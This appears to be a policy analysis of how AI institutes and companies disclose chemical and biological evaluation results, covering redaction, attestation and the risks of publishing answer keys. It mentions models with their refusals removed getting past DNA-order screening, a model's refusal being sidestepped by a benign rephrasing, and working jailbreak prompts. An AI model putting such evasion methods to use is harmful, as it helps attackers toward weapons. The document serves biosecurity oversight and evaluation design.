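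Such a strict rule could push companies to publish dangerous material, so it has an exception. A company loses no points for leaving out sensitive information if it confirms in the report that it gave that specific information to an independent party. That party must then provide an attestation, a statement confirming that it has seen the withheld material and giving its conclusions. The exception covers methods of getting round safeguards. If a company can't publish its prompts, an outsider can attest that it tried hard enough to bring out the model's full ability.

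Under a separate rule for test items, a report must include at least one question with a sample answer. The company may redact major parts of both, as long as the remaining text shows how complex the task is. To earn the full point, the company must also state whether the example is typical of the test in difficulty and relevance to the threat.

McCaslin and colleagues illustrated this with an imaginary example. The question asks for a detailed laboratory protocol for altering a pathogen. They blacked out the pathogen and the trait to be altered but left a list of four things the answer should cover, including safety. They replaced almost all of the sample answer with notes about its length, for example that four steps take about 600 words. According to a final note, the question is at the 54th percentile for difficulty and its technical detail is typical of the test.

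A reader learns from this that the test demands long written answers in several parts and that this question is about average. The reader still can't tell whether the sample answer is right, so somebody has to check the answer key in private. An official very worried about attention hazards might object even to the outline.

The exception has weaknesses. A company earns the same point for withholding a detail and getting an attestation as for publishing it, so it has little reason to publish anything awkward. The exception also covers proprietary methods, so it treats commercial secrets the same way as weapons information. And the attestation only has to be "relevant to this information", which a one-line letter might satisfy.

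*Audit Cards* (2025) gives a fuller list of what an audit report should cover: who the auditors are, what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. It found that most existing evaluation reports omit the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model. Without those details, readers cannot easily tell whether an attestation is independent.

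### Partial disclosure in practice

SecureBio's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 keeps the questions private but gives the dates, the settings and the scores with margins of error. It covers two pre-release versions, which SecureBio had access to from 2 to 9 April 2026 with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions mostly about experiments that have gone wrong, the later version scored 52.0%, plus or minus 0.3 points, which was higher than every virologist who had taken the test.

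Three SecureBio scientists also spent about 22 hours questioning the models. The report lists their fields and their combined 36 years of laboratory experience, and states that nobody systematically tested the safeguards against jailbreaks.

It also contains a redacted answer from a real test. The model declined to recommend a protein design tool for a risky purpose, but then recommended one for harmless work that was also a correct answer to the original question. SecureBio replaced the purpose and the tool's name with labels such as "one correct answer", so readers can see that the refusal failed without learning which tool the model named.

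SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* follows the same approach for a model that OpenAI released to a limited group of organisations in June 2026. A version of the model with its refusals removed got past a commercial system for screening DNA orders on most attempts. SecureBio disclosed that the method was already known and would be inconvenient in practice, but did not name the method or the screening system in its public summary.

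SecureBio also published a comparison that names models, whereas the UK institute's comparison used the labels "Model A" and "Model B". SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology requests, while the best models refuse more than 90%. Its public dashboard gives scores for models from nine companies over more than three years. All of this work is about biology, so it does not fill the gap on chemistry.

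Because the reports name models and give numbers, readers can also spot discrepancies that readers of the Trends Report had no way to see. The June summary gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 68% on a test of very rare specialist knowledge, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies roughly 59% for the older model. In April, SecureBio had reported 53.2% for the pre-release GPT-5.5. The released model may have been better, or SecureBio may have changed its settings or the test.

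SecureBio goes further by sharing the questions in its Virology Capabilities Test with outsiders it approves. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions, which other experts reviewed without knowing who had written them. SecureBio dropped any question that a non-expert could answer by searching the web. It also left out a small part of virology that it judged too hazardous, so even someone who obtained the whole test would not get that material.

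According to SecureBio's *Virology Capabilities Test*, any organisation with a track record in biosecurity or AI safety can get the dataset free on request, subject to export restrictions. That includes AI developers, universities and government agencies. Everyone else can see two sample questions.

Controlled release lets other people run the test. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer reports using the July 2026 version, which has 279 questions instead of 322, and running only the 107 that don't need images. A score from that subset can't be compared with GPT-5.5's 52.0%, and readers know this only because the developer named the version and the subset.

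A developer that has the questions could also train on them. SecureBio forbids this and takes precautions in case a company breaks the rule. It never shares some of its tasks, and it compares a model's scores on those with the model's scores on the rest. A model that does much better on the shared tasks has probably seen them before. SecureBio also puts canary strings, distinctive pieces of text, into its tests so that it can look for leaked copies. It doesn't give companies the solutions to its private tests.

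WMDP, the public multiple-choice test from 2024, is an older example of sorting material by risk. Its makers filtered out sensitive information and published the questions, but restricted access to the accompanying collection of biology papers, which researchers use in experiments on making a model forget dangerous knowledge. On SecureBio's request form, applicants give their affiliations and the names of all collaborators, and promise not to pass the collection on. If the papers were already in print, the form mainly protects the selection, which is an attention hazard. The check can't be very thorough, because the form tells applicants to write in if they haven't received the data within 24 hours.

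### California's rule on redactions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has a rule on redactions that an institute could copy, though the law applies to companies that train frontier models, not governments. The largest of these companies must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon, along with the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

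A company may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must then "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version and keep the unredacted information for five years.

The duty to justify each redaction would change official reports the most. Under a rule like California's, the UK institute would have to tell readers whether each redaction protected the public or a company. A duty to keep the full text would change less, since both governments already have laws on official records. But it would let a later minister, court or committee check whether the stated reason was true.

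The rule has a large loophole. A company has to describe a redaction only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", and the company itself decides how much that is. Some limit makes sense for attention hazards, because sometimes even the explanation would reveal too much. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties. An earlier version of the bill would also have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill.

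### Who checks the institutes

McCaslin and colleagues suggest that government institutes act as the independent party for companies. In one of their sample passages, a company shares its risk thresholds with both the UK institute and the US centre before running any tests. This works less well when an institute runs the test and withholds the details, because it can't independently check its own work.

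An outsider checking an institute would need to understand the science, have clearance for any classified material, and be able to criticise the government without being punished for it. No existing body is strong on all three.

| Candidate | What it could see | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Partner country's institute | Unclassified tests, and classified ones if both governments agree | Distance from the government it is checking |
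| Parliamentary or congressional committee | Officials' reasons for withholding, and sometimes classified papers | Scientific expertise |
| State auditor | Records of which tests took place and who approved each redaction | Specialists in chemistry and biology |
| Cleared research centre | Classified tests | Distance from the agencies that fund it |
| Academic panel | Unclassified questions and answer keys | Clearance for classified tests |

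Staff at partner institutes in other countries already know how to run these tests. The British and American institutes have published joint work since 2024, and both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members also include Canada, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. But the network exists to develop shared ways of measuring AI, not to audit its members.

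The British institute would also find it hard to criticise its American counterpart, because a harsh public verdict on an American chemistry test could again threaten its access to American models. The US centre has published no model assessment since July, so it is poorly placed to reassure the British public. A country with less at stake, such as Canada, might make a better attester if it had enough specialists.

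Legislators on committees can ask officials why they withheld something, and unlike a panel of scientists, they represent the public. They already hear about published tests. Pannu (2025), a witness at a House hearing on AI and biology, cited the Virology Capabilities Test as evidence that some models outperform expert virologists.

Getting withheld results is harder, and even letters from members of Congress about the US centre appear to have received no public answer. In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee reads classified material, but it mainly oversees the intelligence agencies, not the department that runs the institute. Few committee members could judge a question about virology, but they are better suited to finding out whether politics influenced a decision.

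Britain's National Audit Office and America's Government Accountability Office check whether public bodies have done what they claim. An auditor could count an institute's chem-bio tests, confirm that each took place, and compare every redaction with the reason on file. This would show whether a missing result was withheld or the test was never run. It wouldn't show whether the answer keys were right unless the auditor hired experts who could check them.

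The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) proposes outside assessors for the classified tests of AI models' hacking ability under Trump's June order. It objects that the NSA director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models. These centres have security clearances and secure buildings, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI companies. Cleared officials would still make the final decision.

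The proposal would be hard to apply to chemistry and biology. The Federation chose these centres for their record in AI and cybersecurity. The obvious equivalents for weapons science are the national laboratories in the TRAINS taskforce, but those laboratories might end up checking their own work. The centres would also be independent of the companies but not of the government, which funds them.

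**Academic panels.** University scientists could check most of what the institutes do, because so much of it is unclassified. They could do it without publishing a single question. Suppose an institute has a private set of 280 questions, about the size of each of the two sets behind the Trends Report, and a panel picks 50 at random to check against the answer key:

- If a fifth of the answers were wrong, the panel would expect to find about ten errors.
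- If the panel found no errors, it could report with 95% confidence that fewer than 15 of the 280 answers were wrong, which is about 5%.

If two specialists each spent an hour on every question in a 50-question sample, the work would take 100 hours. The panel would have to choose the sample itself, because an institute could otherwise offer its 50 best questions. The panel might also miss errors that only a narrower specialist would notice.

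SecureBio has too many ties to the bodies it would be checking to review the biology questions, though it otherwise seems well suited. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports a research contract with the US centre and licences for several leading AI companies. SecureBio also belongs to a group that supplies biology tests to the European Commission, and its staff wrote *ReproBAIT* with the UK institute. These are respectable jobs, and SecureBio says it discloses its conflicts of interest. Few people know enough about both biology and AI to do these checks, and governments and companies have already hired many of them.

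The checks could be split up. Professors could check a sample of the questions, auditors could check the records, and a committee could ask about motives. Only the classified tests would need someone with clearance, who would have to come from either a partner government or a research centre that depends on its own government.

### Trust and exclusion

An attestation replaces trust in the institute with trust in the attester. People accept a company's audited accounts without seeing the invoices, but financial auditors follow published rules and can be sued for bad work. Attesters of AI tests have no comparable rules, and there is no clear way to hold them responsible for mistakes.

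The attester may not be free to speak either. METR (2026) opened its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which tested the model on software tasks, by disclosing that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR was right to tell readers, but they still can't know whether OpenAI changed anything. SecureBio's rule that developers may not cut unfavourable findings is much better. Before seeing any of the material, a government's attester would need a written guarantee that its unfavourable findings can't be cut and that it may announce when the institute has refused to show it something.

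Experts can also disagree in good faith, as they did over Humanity's Last Exam, and an attestation with a single signature would hide such a dispute. Under one of STREAM's criteria, companies should report notable disagreements about their results, and an attestation could include dissenting opinions in the same way.

Restricted groups can also keep out the people most likely to object. The Virology Capabilities Test team decides who has a good enough track record to receive the test. A chemist who has never worked on biosecurity but thinks these tests measure the wrong thing might not qualify, and a good laboratory in a country subject to export restrictions might not either. Critics who get in have to keep the details secret, so they may be unable to explain publicly what is wrong with a test.

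An institute could reduce the problem by letting a national science academy choose the reviewers, requiring at least one known sceptic, and publishing the number of people it turned away. But every additional reviewer makes a leak more likely. SecureBio can share its virology questions fairly widely because it removed the most hazardous material first. An institute that kept such material in its test would probably want only a few reviewers, working in its own offices and taking no copies home, which would exclude any critic who couldn't get there.

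## Whether the withheld details would help an attacker

Letting trusted outsiders read withheld material takes work and excludes some critics, so it is worth doing only for material that would help an attacker. How much the material would help depends on what the attacker already has, which by late 2026 includes chatbots that outscore specialists. Nobody appears to have published an experiment measuring whether novices do better with a leaked chem-bio test. The closest evidence comes from an old dispute over bird flu research, a drug company's experiment with toxic molecules, and the UK institute's work on whether AI can fill in the missing parts of a method.

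### The bird flu papers

By 2011 the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. That year Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each submitted a paper on a version they had made that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The US government had helped fund both projects.

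Officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review the papers. The board could only advise because it had no legal power over the journals, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025). Six years earlier it had quickly supported publishing work on the 1918 flu virus, according to *Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014). This time it unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements. The government promised a secure channel through which health officials and scientists with a good reason could get the missing parts.

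Nobody managed to set up that channel. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012), a report for Congress, lists the obstacles. Someone had to store the details, decide who should receive them, and punish people who passed them on. Countries that supplied virus samples did so under an international agreement that promised them a share of the benefits, and they might stop if the US government kept the results from them. American export law exempts fundamental research, but research loses that status if the government reviews it for security before publication. A professor might then need a licence to explain the work to a foreign student. Gottron and Shea thought that enough federal money might solve these problems, but board member Ken Berns said in *One Study, Two Paths* that no agency was willing to take on the job.

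In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted versions under tight security. They agreed that redaction was not viable for these two papers because health officials urgently needed the results. Some also said that a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing, because the methods were not new. If they were right, redaction would have kept the details only from amateurs, who could do little with them.

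The board met again at the end of March, read revised manuscripts and heard a classified briefing. It now voted unanimously to back full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to back full publication of a further revised version of Fouchier's. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought the information would not enable misuse in the near term and could help officials watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding it could damage international cooperation on flu. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse, and that existing surveillance was too poor to make much use of the findings.

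Part of the change came from clearer writing. According to CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*, *Science* promised that the revised paper would make clear that Fouchier's virus had not killed ferrets that caught it through the air. The original alarm was therefore partly based on a misunderstanding of what the researchers had made. But the 18 voting members had these clarifications when they met in March, and a third of them still disagreed with the rest about whether the details would help an attacker. This suggests that expert opinion on that question is weak evidence, even when the experts have read everything.

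Both journals published the papers in 2012. *Nature*'s editors, who had commissioned their own assessment of the risks, announced that they would not consider redacting key details or limiting access in future. The editor of *Science* supported an international system for sharing such material with people who needed it. Ehrlich, another board member, wrote in *H5N1* (2014) that there was still no consensus on how to oversee such research. No misuse of the papers appears to have come to light since, but this doesn't prove the majority right, because the minority feared a rare disaster, which can take decades to happen.

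Restricted sharing looks more workable for AI tests than it was for the flu papers. Health officials around the world had a claim to the flu results, so a secure channel needed to reach many countries quickly. The answer key to an AI test needs perhaps a dozen readers, and it records things that specialists already know, whereas the flu papers reported a discovery.

### A drug company's toxic molecules

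The best-known chemistry case began in 2020, when the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, how people might misuse AI drug-discovery software. To find out, Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins of the company set their software, which normally avoids toxic molecules, to look for them. In under six hours, on a computer from 2015, it proposed 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

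Urbina and Ekins published the result in 2022 with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi. They disclosed that they had done it and how little effort it took but withheld operational detail, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of computational drug design. They also stopped before using software to narrow the list and before making or testing any of the molecules.

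Some doubted that the list mattered. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. In *A different shade of grey* (2022), von Csefalvay called the danger an "unreasonable spectre" and said the world already has enough chemical weapons. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins, thought that such software could still speed up making a chemical weapon.

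Withholding the raw list probably protected very little. Anyone able to use it could have produced a similar one overnight with open data, and anyone else would have had only 40,000 guesses. A short list checked by chemists would have been much more useful to an attacker, and Urbina and Ekins chose not to create one. An institute's answer key is more like the short list, because its writers have already chosen the questions that matter and checked the answers. It therefore deserves more protection than a model's raw output.

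The precedent is thin, though. It is a single case, and nobody has tested whether the molecules are as toxic as the software predicted.

### Rebuilding a tool from its description

The UK institute's October 2026 experiment comes closest to measuring how much protection withholding a method provides. Muthupandiyan and colleagues tested how well publishing only a paper about a biological AI tool protects it from being copied by someone with an AI coding agent.

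Each agent had 12 hours on one graphics processor, the training data, and no internet access. In half of the attempts the agent also got the complete paper, and in the other half it got only the abstract. Four AI models each tried to copy three tools, with three attempts per tool in each condition. A separate system then scored each copy against the original on one measure of performance, with 100% meaning that the copy did as well as the original. The tasks were ordinary molecule and protein design and involved nothing dangerous.

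| Tool | Average with abstract only | Average with full paper | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed tool that designs small molecules | About 101% | About 100% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN, which finds protein sequences to fit a shape | 84.5% | 92.2% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures | No clear success | No clear success | $31.24 |

On ProteinMPNN, agents given only the abstract scored 7.7 points lower on average than agents given the paper. Claude Opus 5 matched the original from the abstract alone, averaging 101.0%, and reached 109.5% with the paper. A score above 100% means the agent tuned its copy to the chosen measure, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues do not claim that the copy was a better tool overall. On the small-molecule tool, the paper made no useful difference because every agent scored near the maximum without it. That score measured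 only whether the molecules were chemically valid, not whether they were useful.

No model rebuilt RFdiffusion3, the tool for which GPT-5.6 Sol submitted known proteins. Opus's two best attempts reached about 60% with structures that lacked a feature common in natural proteins. The 12-hour time limit may partly explain this failure, since the developers' own training code scored zero when the researchers ran it for that long.

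The agents may also have remembered some of the answers. ProteinMPNN has been public since 2022, and an AI judge found signs of recall in 17 of the 24 attempts at it, compared with 3 of 24 for the unnamed tool. A remembered method would be as useful to an attacker as one the agent worked out, but an agent couldn't remember an institute's secret method that was never public. The results for ProteinMPNN therefore probably overstate how easily an agent could reconstruct one.

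The experiment therefore gives moderate evidence that hiding the middle of a method does little once its outline is public and the ingredients are available. It doesn't show that secrecy is useless, because the researchers supplied the training data, which someone copying the method in practice would have to find. They suggest studying controls on data further. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn more broadly that coding agents could help people get round safeguards by modifying or building harmful biological tools.

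Most of the method details behind an institute's own test reports describe how it measured a model, such as how long the model had, which tools it used and how many attempts it made. A competent engineer could reconstruct these details in a few days and would learn nothing about weapons from them. Working prompts that defeat a model's safeguards are the exception. A prompt that defeated the safeguards of the better-protected of the two models in the Trends Report would have saved an expert more than seven hours, and an amateur far more. Such a prompt loses most of its value when the company blocks it.

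AISI seems to accept that general techniques can be public. In February 2026 it published a post introducing an automated way to generate attacks that work against the best-defended systems.

### What hiding a model's name protects

A name could tell an attacker which model knows the most or which one refuses the least, and these are worth different amounts.

An attacker can already find out easily which model performs best from companies' system cards or SecureBio's dashboard. The choice also matters less than it used to. Every leading model in the Trends Report beat the experts at troubleshooting, so an attacker would lose little by using the third-best model.

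Knowing which model has the weakest safeguards is more useful. An attacker who knew the real names of Model A and Model B in the Trends Report would start with Model A. Attackers can also find the weakest model by trying several chatbots, though this takes time and may get some accounts banned. SecureBio and the US centre have both named models when reporting how often the models refuse or answer risky biology questions. There seems to be no public evidence that attackers acted on these reports, but researchers would struggle to detect it if they had.

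Withholding a model's name helps hide a weakness that the company hasn't fixed yet, but delaying the name would work just as well. An institute could publish it once the company has repaired the safeguard or withdrawn the model. Delay doesn't work for open-weight models, because nobody can repair copies that people have already downloaded. But people in the field already know that users can strip the refusals out of any open-weight model, so naming one reveals less than it seems to.

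Naming the five colour-coded models of May 2024 would not help an attacker today, so their continued anonymity has little to do with weapons.

### When the model knows more than the key

As models improve, a leaked answer key adds less to what an attacker could learn by asking a model. The Trends Report gives biology troubleshooting scores of 44% for the experts and roughly 83% for the best model, which offer a rough idea of how much a leaked key still adds.

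The answer key adds certainty. Suppose a job has ten tricky points, and a mistake at any of them ruins it. Someone following a model that has an 83% chance of being right at each point would get all ten right about 16% of the time. With a source that is right 44% of the time, they would succeed about once in 3,700 attempts. A perfect key for those ten points would still be valuable, because it would raise the 16% to 100%. If the model improved to 95% at each point, the person would succeed 60% of the time without a key, so having one would less than double their chance of success.

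This calculation is crude. A rubric score isn't a probability, and people notice failures and try again. More importantly, a test covers hundreds of scattered questions, and few would match the ten that a particular person needs, so a real answer key would be less useful than the calculation implies. Specialists' answer keys also contain errors, as the checks on Humanity's Last Exam showed, and those errors matter more once the model is often a better source than the key.

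Models' refusals and uneven abilities slow this shift. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that leading models consistently matched or beat PhD biologists on well-documented technical procedures but had mixed results on tasks that needed creativity.

An institute could use this unevenness to sort its questions. If freely downloadable models answer a question correctly nearly every time, publishing the answer gives an attacker almost nothing new, and the institute could release the question after retiring it from the test. A question that every model gets wrong should stay secret, because its answer key may be the only convenient source of the right answer. Even an easy question could draw an attacker's attention to a dangerous topic, so someone would have to read each one before release. As models improve, the institute could release more of its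 questions.

### Judgements by layer

The clearest precedents are for publishing broad conclusions. Even at its most cautious, the biosecurity board unanimously wanted the journals to publish the general finding about H5N1, and Urbina and his colleagues published theirs as a warning. Both accepted that publication would create some attention hazard. A narrower conclusion, such as which step towards a weapon has just become easy, would give skilled people a better starting point, much as the abstract did for the coding agents.

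Companies have published overall scores for years with no publicly known harm. Scores for each task are riskier, for the same reason that narrow conclusions are. An attacker learns almost nothing from knowing that a test took place, unless the test's title is very specific.

The table gives a judgement for each layer and rates the evidence behind it. "Moderate" means at least one experiment or well-documented precedent bears on the question, and "weak" means the judgement relies mainly on reasoning. No layer has strong evidence, because nobody has directly measured what attackers gain.

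| Layer | Likely help to an attacker | Available elsewhere? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items and answer keys | Real for questions that models still get wrong, small for the rest | Increasingly, from the models themselves | Weak |
| Grading rules | Detailed rubrics help as much as answer keys; who graded and how often they agreed, almost none | Same as for answer keys | Weak |
| Elicitation and method | Large for working ways round safeguards, until the company blocks them; otherwise very small | General techniques, yes; a specific unblocked prompt, often not | Moderate |
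| Scores and uncertainty | Very small for overall scores; small but real for scores by task | Overall scores, often | Moderate for overall scores, weak for scores by task |
| Model names | Very small for ability; small to moderate for an unfixed weakness | Mostly, for ability; by trial and error, for weaknesses | Moderate for ability, weak for weaknesses |
| Conclusion about risk | Very small if broad, larger if it singles out a step | Broad conclusions, yes | Moderate |
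| Fact of the test | Almost none | Often | Weak, but nothing points the other way |

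## How much a reader can check from what is published

Most of the withheld details would be of little help to an attacker, so it matters how much readers lose without them. The loss varies a lot between figures. Some of the UK institute's results hold up well when a reader works backwards from the few published numbers. Others could describe a large effect or a modest one, and an outsider can't tell which.

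### Scoring the Trends Report

STREAM, the reporting checklist by McCaslin and colleagues, can be used to count what is missing from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Five of the checklist's 28 criteria don't apply because they are for tests with human graders or without a human baseline. The other 23 fall into six groups. A report partly meets a criterion if it includes the required minimum but not everything needed for the full point.

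The marks in the table are this reference's own. They cover Biology QA and Chemistry QA, the institute's two private question sets, because STREAM is a standard for question sets, not uplift studies. The last group of criteria applies to the whole chem-bio part of the report.

STREAM is a harsh standard for AISI's report. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it for reports on a single model, but AISI's report summarises tests of more than 30. One criterion covers how long a company's safety team had to study the results before release, and the table omits it because it doesn't apply to a survey. STREAM also counts only what is in the document itself, so AISI gets no credit for the methods pages it links to.

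The last column gives a judgement on whether security could explain the gap. "Company" means that a company's interests are the likelier reason.

| Group | Criterion | Mark | Reason | Security reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Which threat the test concerns | Not met | Describes skills and mentions people with harmful intentions, but not what they might make | In part |
| Threat | What score would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability | Not met | No threshold, only a comparison with experts | No |
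| Threat | Sample question and answer | Not met | None | In part |
| Grading | Number of questions | Met | "Over 280" in each set | – |
| Grading | Answer format and scoring | Partly | Open-ended answers, but nothing on how partly right answers counted | No |
| Grading | Who wrote and checked the answer key | Not met | Calls the sets "privately developed" without giving anyone's qualifications | No |
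| Grading | Which AI model did the grading | Not met | Several language models, unnamed | No |
| Grading | How the automatic grading worked | Not met | No outline of the rubric or instructions | In part |
| Grading | Whether anyone checked the grader | Not met | Calls this a continuing priority, but gives no result for these questions | No |
| Elicitation | Model versions | Not met | Unnamed | Company |
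| Elicitation | Safeguards on or off | Not met | Only that they sometimes differed from the public version's | Company |
| Elicitation | Prompts, tools and settings | Not met | None for the question sets | In part |
| Results | Scores | Partly | Two relative figures for biology; chemistry only on a chart | No |
| Results | Uncertainty and number of runs | Partly | A formula and 10 runs, but no margin of error in the text | No |
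| Results | Results under other conditions | Not met | None, and no statement that nobody tried any | No |
| Baseline | Number of experts and their qualifications | Not met | Qualifications, but no number | No |
| Baseline | Experts' scores | Partly | 38% and 48%, without a margin of error | No |
| Baseline | Experts' time, tools and incentives | Not met | None | No |
| Interpretation | Conclusion about risk | Partly | Says barriers to risky research are eroding, but gives no level of risk | In part |
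| Interpretation | What result would have changed the conclusion | Not met | None | No |
| Interpretation | Near-term predictions | Not met | Warns readers not to treat the report as a forecast | No |
| Interpretation | Uncertainties and disagreements | Partly | General limitations, but nothing on disagreements | No |

The report fully meets one of 22 criteria, partly meets six and fails 15. A more generous grader might give half a point each for the description of the threat and the remark about checking the grader, which would leave 13 failures.

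The joint British and American reports of 2024 suit STREAM better because each is about one model. In their technical report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the institutes were then called, identified the model and its release date. They used LAB-Bench, so a reader can find out who wrote the answer key, and they tested the model with and without biology software. The report would therefore earn at least half a point each for model versions, the answer key and other test conditions, for which the Trends Report earns nothing. The three criteria on automatic grading do not apply because LAB-Bench is multiple-choice.

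The institutes needed an automatic grader for their safeguard tests, and they printed the American grader's prompt in an appendix. The joint report is weaker on interpretation, because the institutes declined to judge whether the model was safe. It was also easier for them to be open in this report, because its biology questions were about ordinary laboratory work.

### How company reports scored in 2025

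AI companies left out many of the same things in the spring of 2025, before STREAM existed. That October, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti scored the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). All three researchers had helped write STREAM. For most tests, two of them independently marked every criterion, the group settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object.

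Scores varied between tests in the same report. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its ProtocolQA test, but only 8 of 22 for its long-form questions on biological risk. The best score was 11 of 23 for Anthropic's tests and 5 of 19 for Google's. The Trends Report's 7 of 22 falls between Google's best score and OpenAI's lower one. These are old scores for obsolete models, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that company reports were becoming more detailed. Nobody appears to have published later STREAM scores.

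All three companies failed to meet the same seven criteria. They gave no sample questions, no full account of elicitation, and no statement of what evidence would have changed their conclusions. The Trends Report lacks all of these too.

Google published Gemini's scores without human scores for comparison. Reed and colleagues could add them because Google had named the tests and other researchers had published human scores for them. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three. Nobody outside the UK institute could add missing human scores for Biology QA.

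The other example is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI used an easier version, in which models pick one correct answer, and reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so o3 seemed to have made no progress. When SecureBio asked both models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Readers could tell why the results differed only because OpenAI had stated which version it used.

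### What a reader can work out

In biology, the institute's experts scored 38%. AISI gave the models' scores only relative to that, as -0.4 in 2022 and +0.6 in 2025. These figures must be proportions, because a score 40 points below the experts' would be -2%. A reader can therefore convert them:

- 2022: 38% × (1 - 0.4) = about 23%
- 2025: 38% × (1 + 0.6) = about 61%

Rounding in the relative figures could move either result by about two points.

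A reader can also calculate an upper limit on the sampling error, which comes from happening to pick unusually easy or hard questions. The institute's formula uses the standard deviation of the questions' success rates, which can't be more than about 0.5 because each rate lies between 0 and 1. Dividing 0.5 by the square root of 280, the number of questions, gives 0.03, or 3 points. The usual 95% margin is about twice that, so the margin on the best model's 61% is at most about 6 points.

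The charts show the score of the best model so far, which slightly overstates that model's ability because the top score among many is partly luck. But each model answered 280 questions ten times, and with 2,800 answers luck adds only a point or two, even when choosing among 30 equally good models.

The experts' 38% is less certain. AISI did not say how many experts there were. If ten people had each answered a share of the questions, and their abilities varied with a standard deviation of 15 points, that variation alone would give the baseline a standard error of nearly 5 points. Still, the models' 23-point lead is too large to be explained by chance in either score.

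Automatic graders sometimes favour answers from models in their own family, according to research that McCaslin and colleagues cite. But grading errors could account for a model's whole lead over the experts only if the institute's graders marked the experts fairly and accepted 37% of the model's wrong answers. In 2024 the institute's automatic grader accepted fewer than 1% of wrong answers. It was much less reliable on partly right answers, and the Trends Report doesn't explain how those counted. Grading errors probably changed the size of the lead but did not create it.

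Mistakes in the answer key are harder to rule out. Suppose a fifth of the key is wrong, and the models repeat every mistake because they learned from the same faulty sources as the question-writers. Then 20 of the models' 61 points would be for wrong answers. On the 80 questions with correct keys, the models would have scored 41, or 51%. If the experts never gave the key's wrong answers, they would have scored 38 on those 80 questions, or 48%, and almost all of the models' lead would be gone.

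This is an extreme case, but no published figure rules it out. Running the test more times would not help, because every run would be graded with the same faulty answer key.

For chemistry, a reader has the experts' 48% and a line on a chart. They could measure the line and do the same calculation, but AISI published no figure to check the result against.

### What 4.7 times the odds could mean

In the institute's uplift study, people with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for viral recovery. This result is harder to interpret because the share of people who succeeded without AI is not given.

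A reader has to assume a base rate to turn the odds ratio into a success rate. If 10% succeed without AI, the odds are 10 to 90, or 0.111. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.7 gives odds of 0.522 with AI, and dividing 0.522 by 1.522 gives a success rate of 34%. The table gives the results for three base rates, and for both ends of the published interval, 2.8 to 7.9.

| Succeed without AI | Succeed with AI | Range from the interval | Times as likely | People needed in each group |
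|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 5% to 14% | 4.4 | About 900 |
| 10% | 34% | 24% to 47% | 3.4 | About 220 |
| 40% | 76% | 65% to 84% | 1.9 | About 140 |

In the top row, AI helps seven more people in every hundred succeed, and nine in ten still fail. In the bottom row, it helps 36 more, but many people could already do the task with a search engine. A policymaker might respond to the first finding by monitoring AI, and to the second by worrying about search engines as well. Whatever the base rate, an odds ratio of 4.7 can't mean a gain of more than 37 percentage points.

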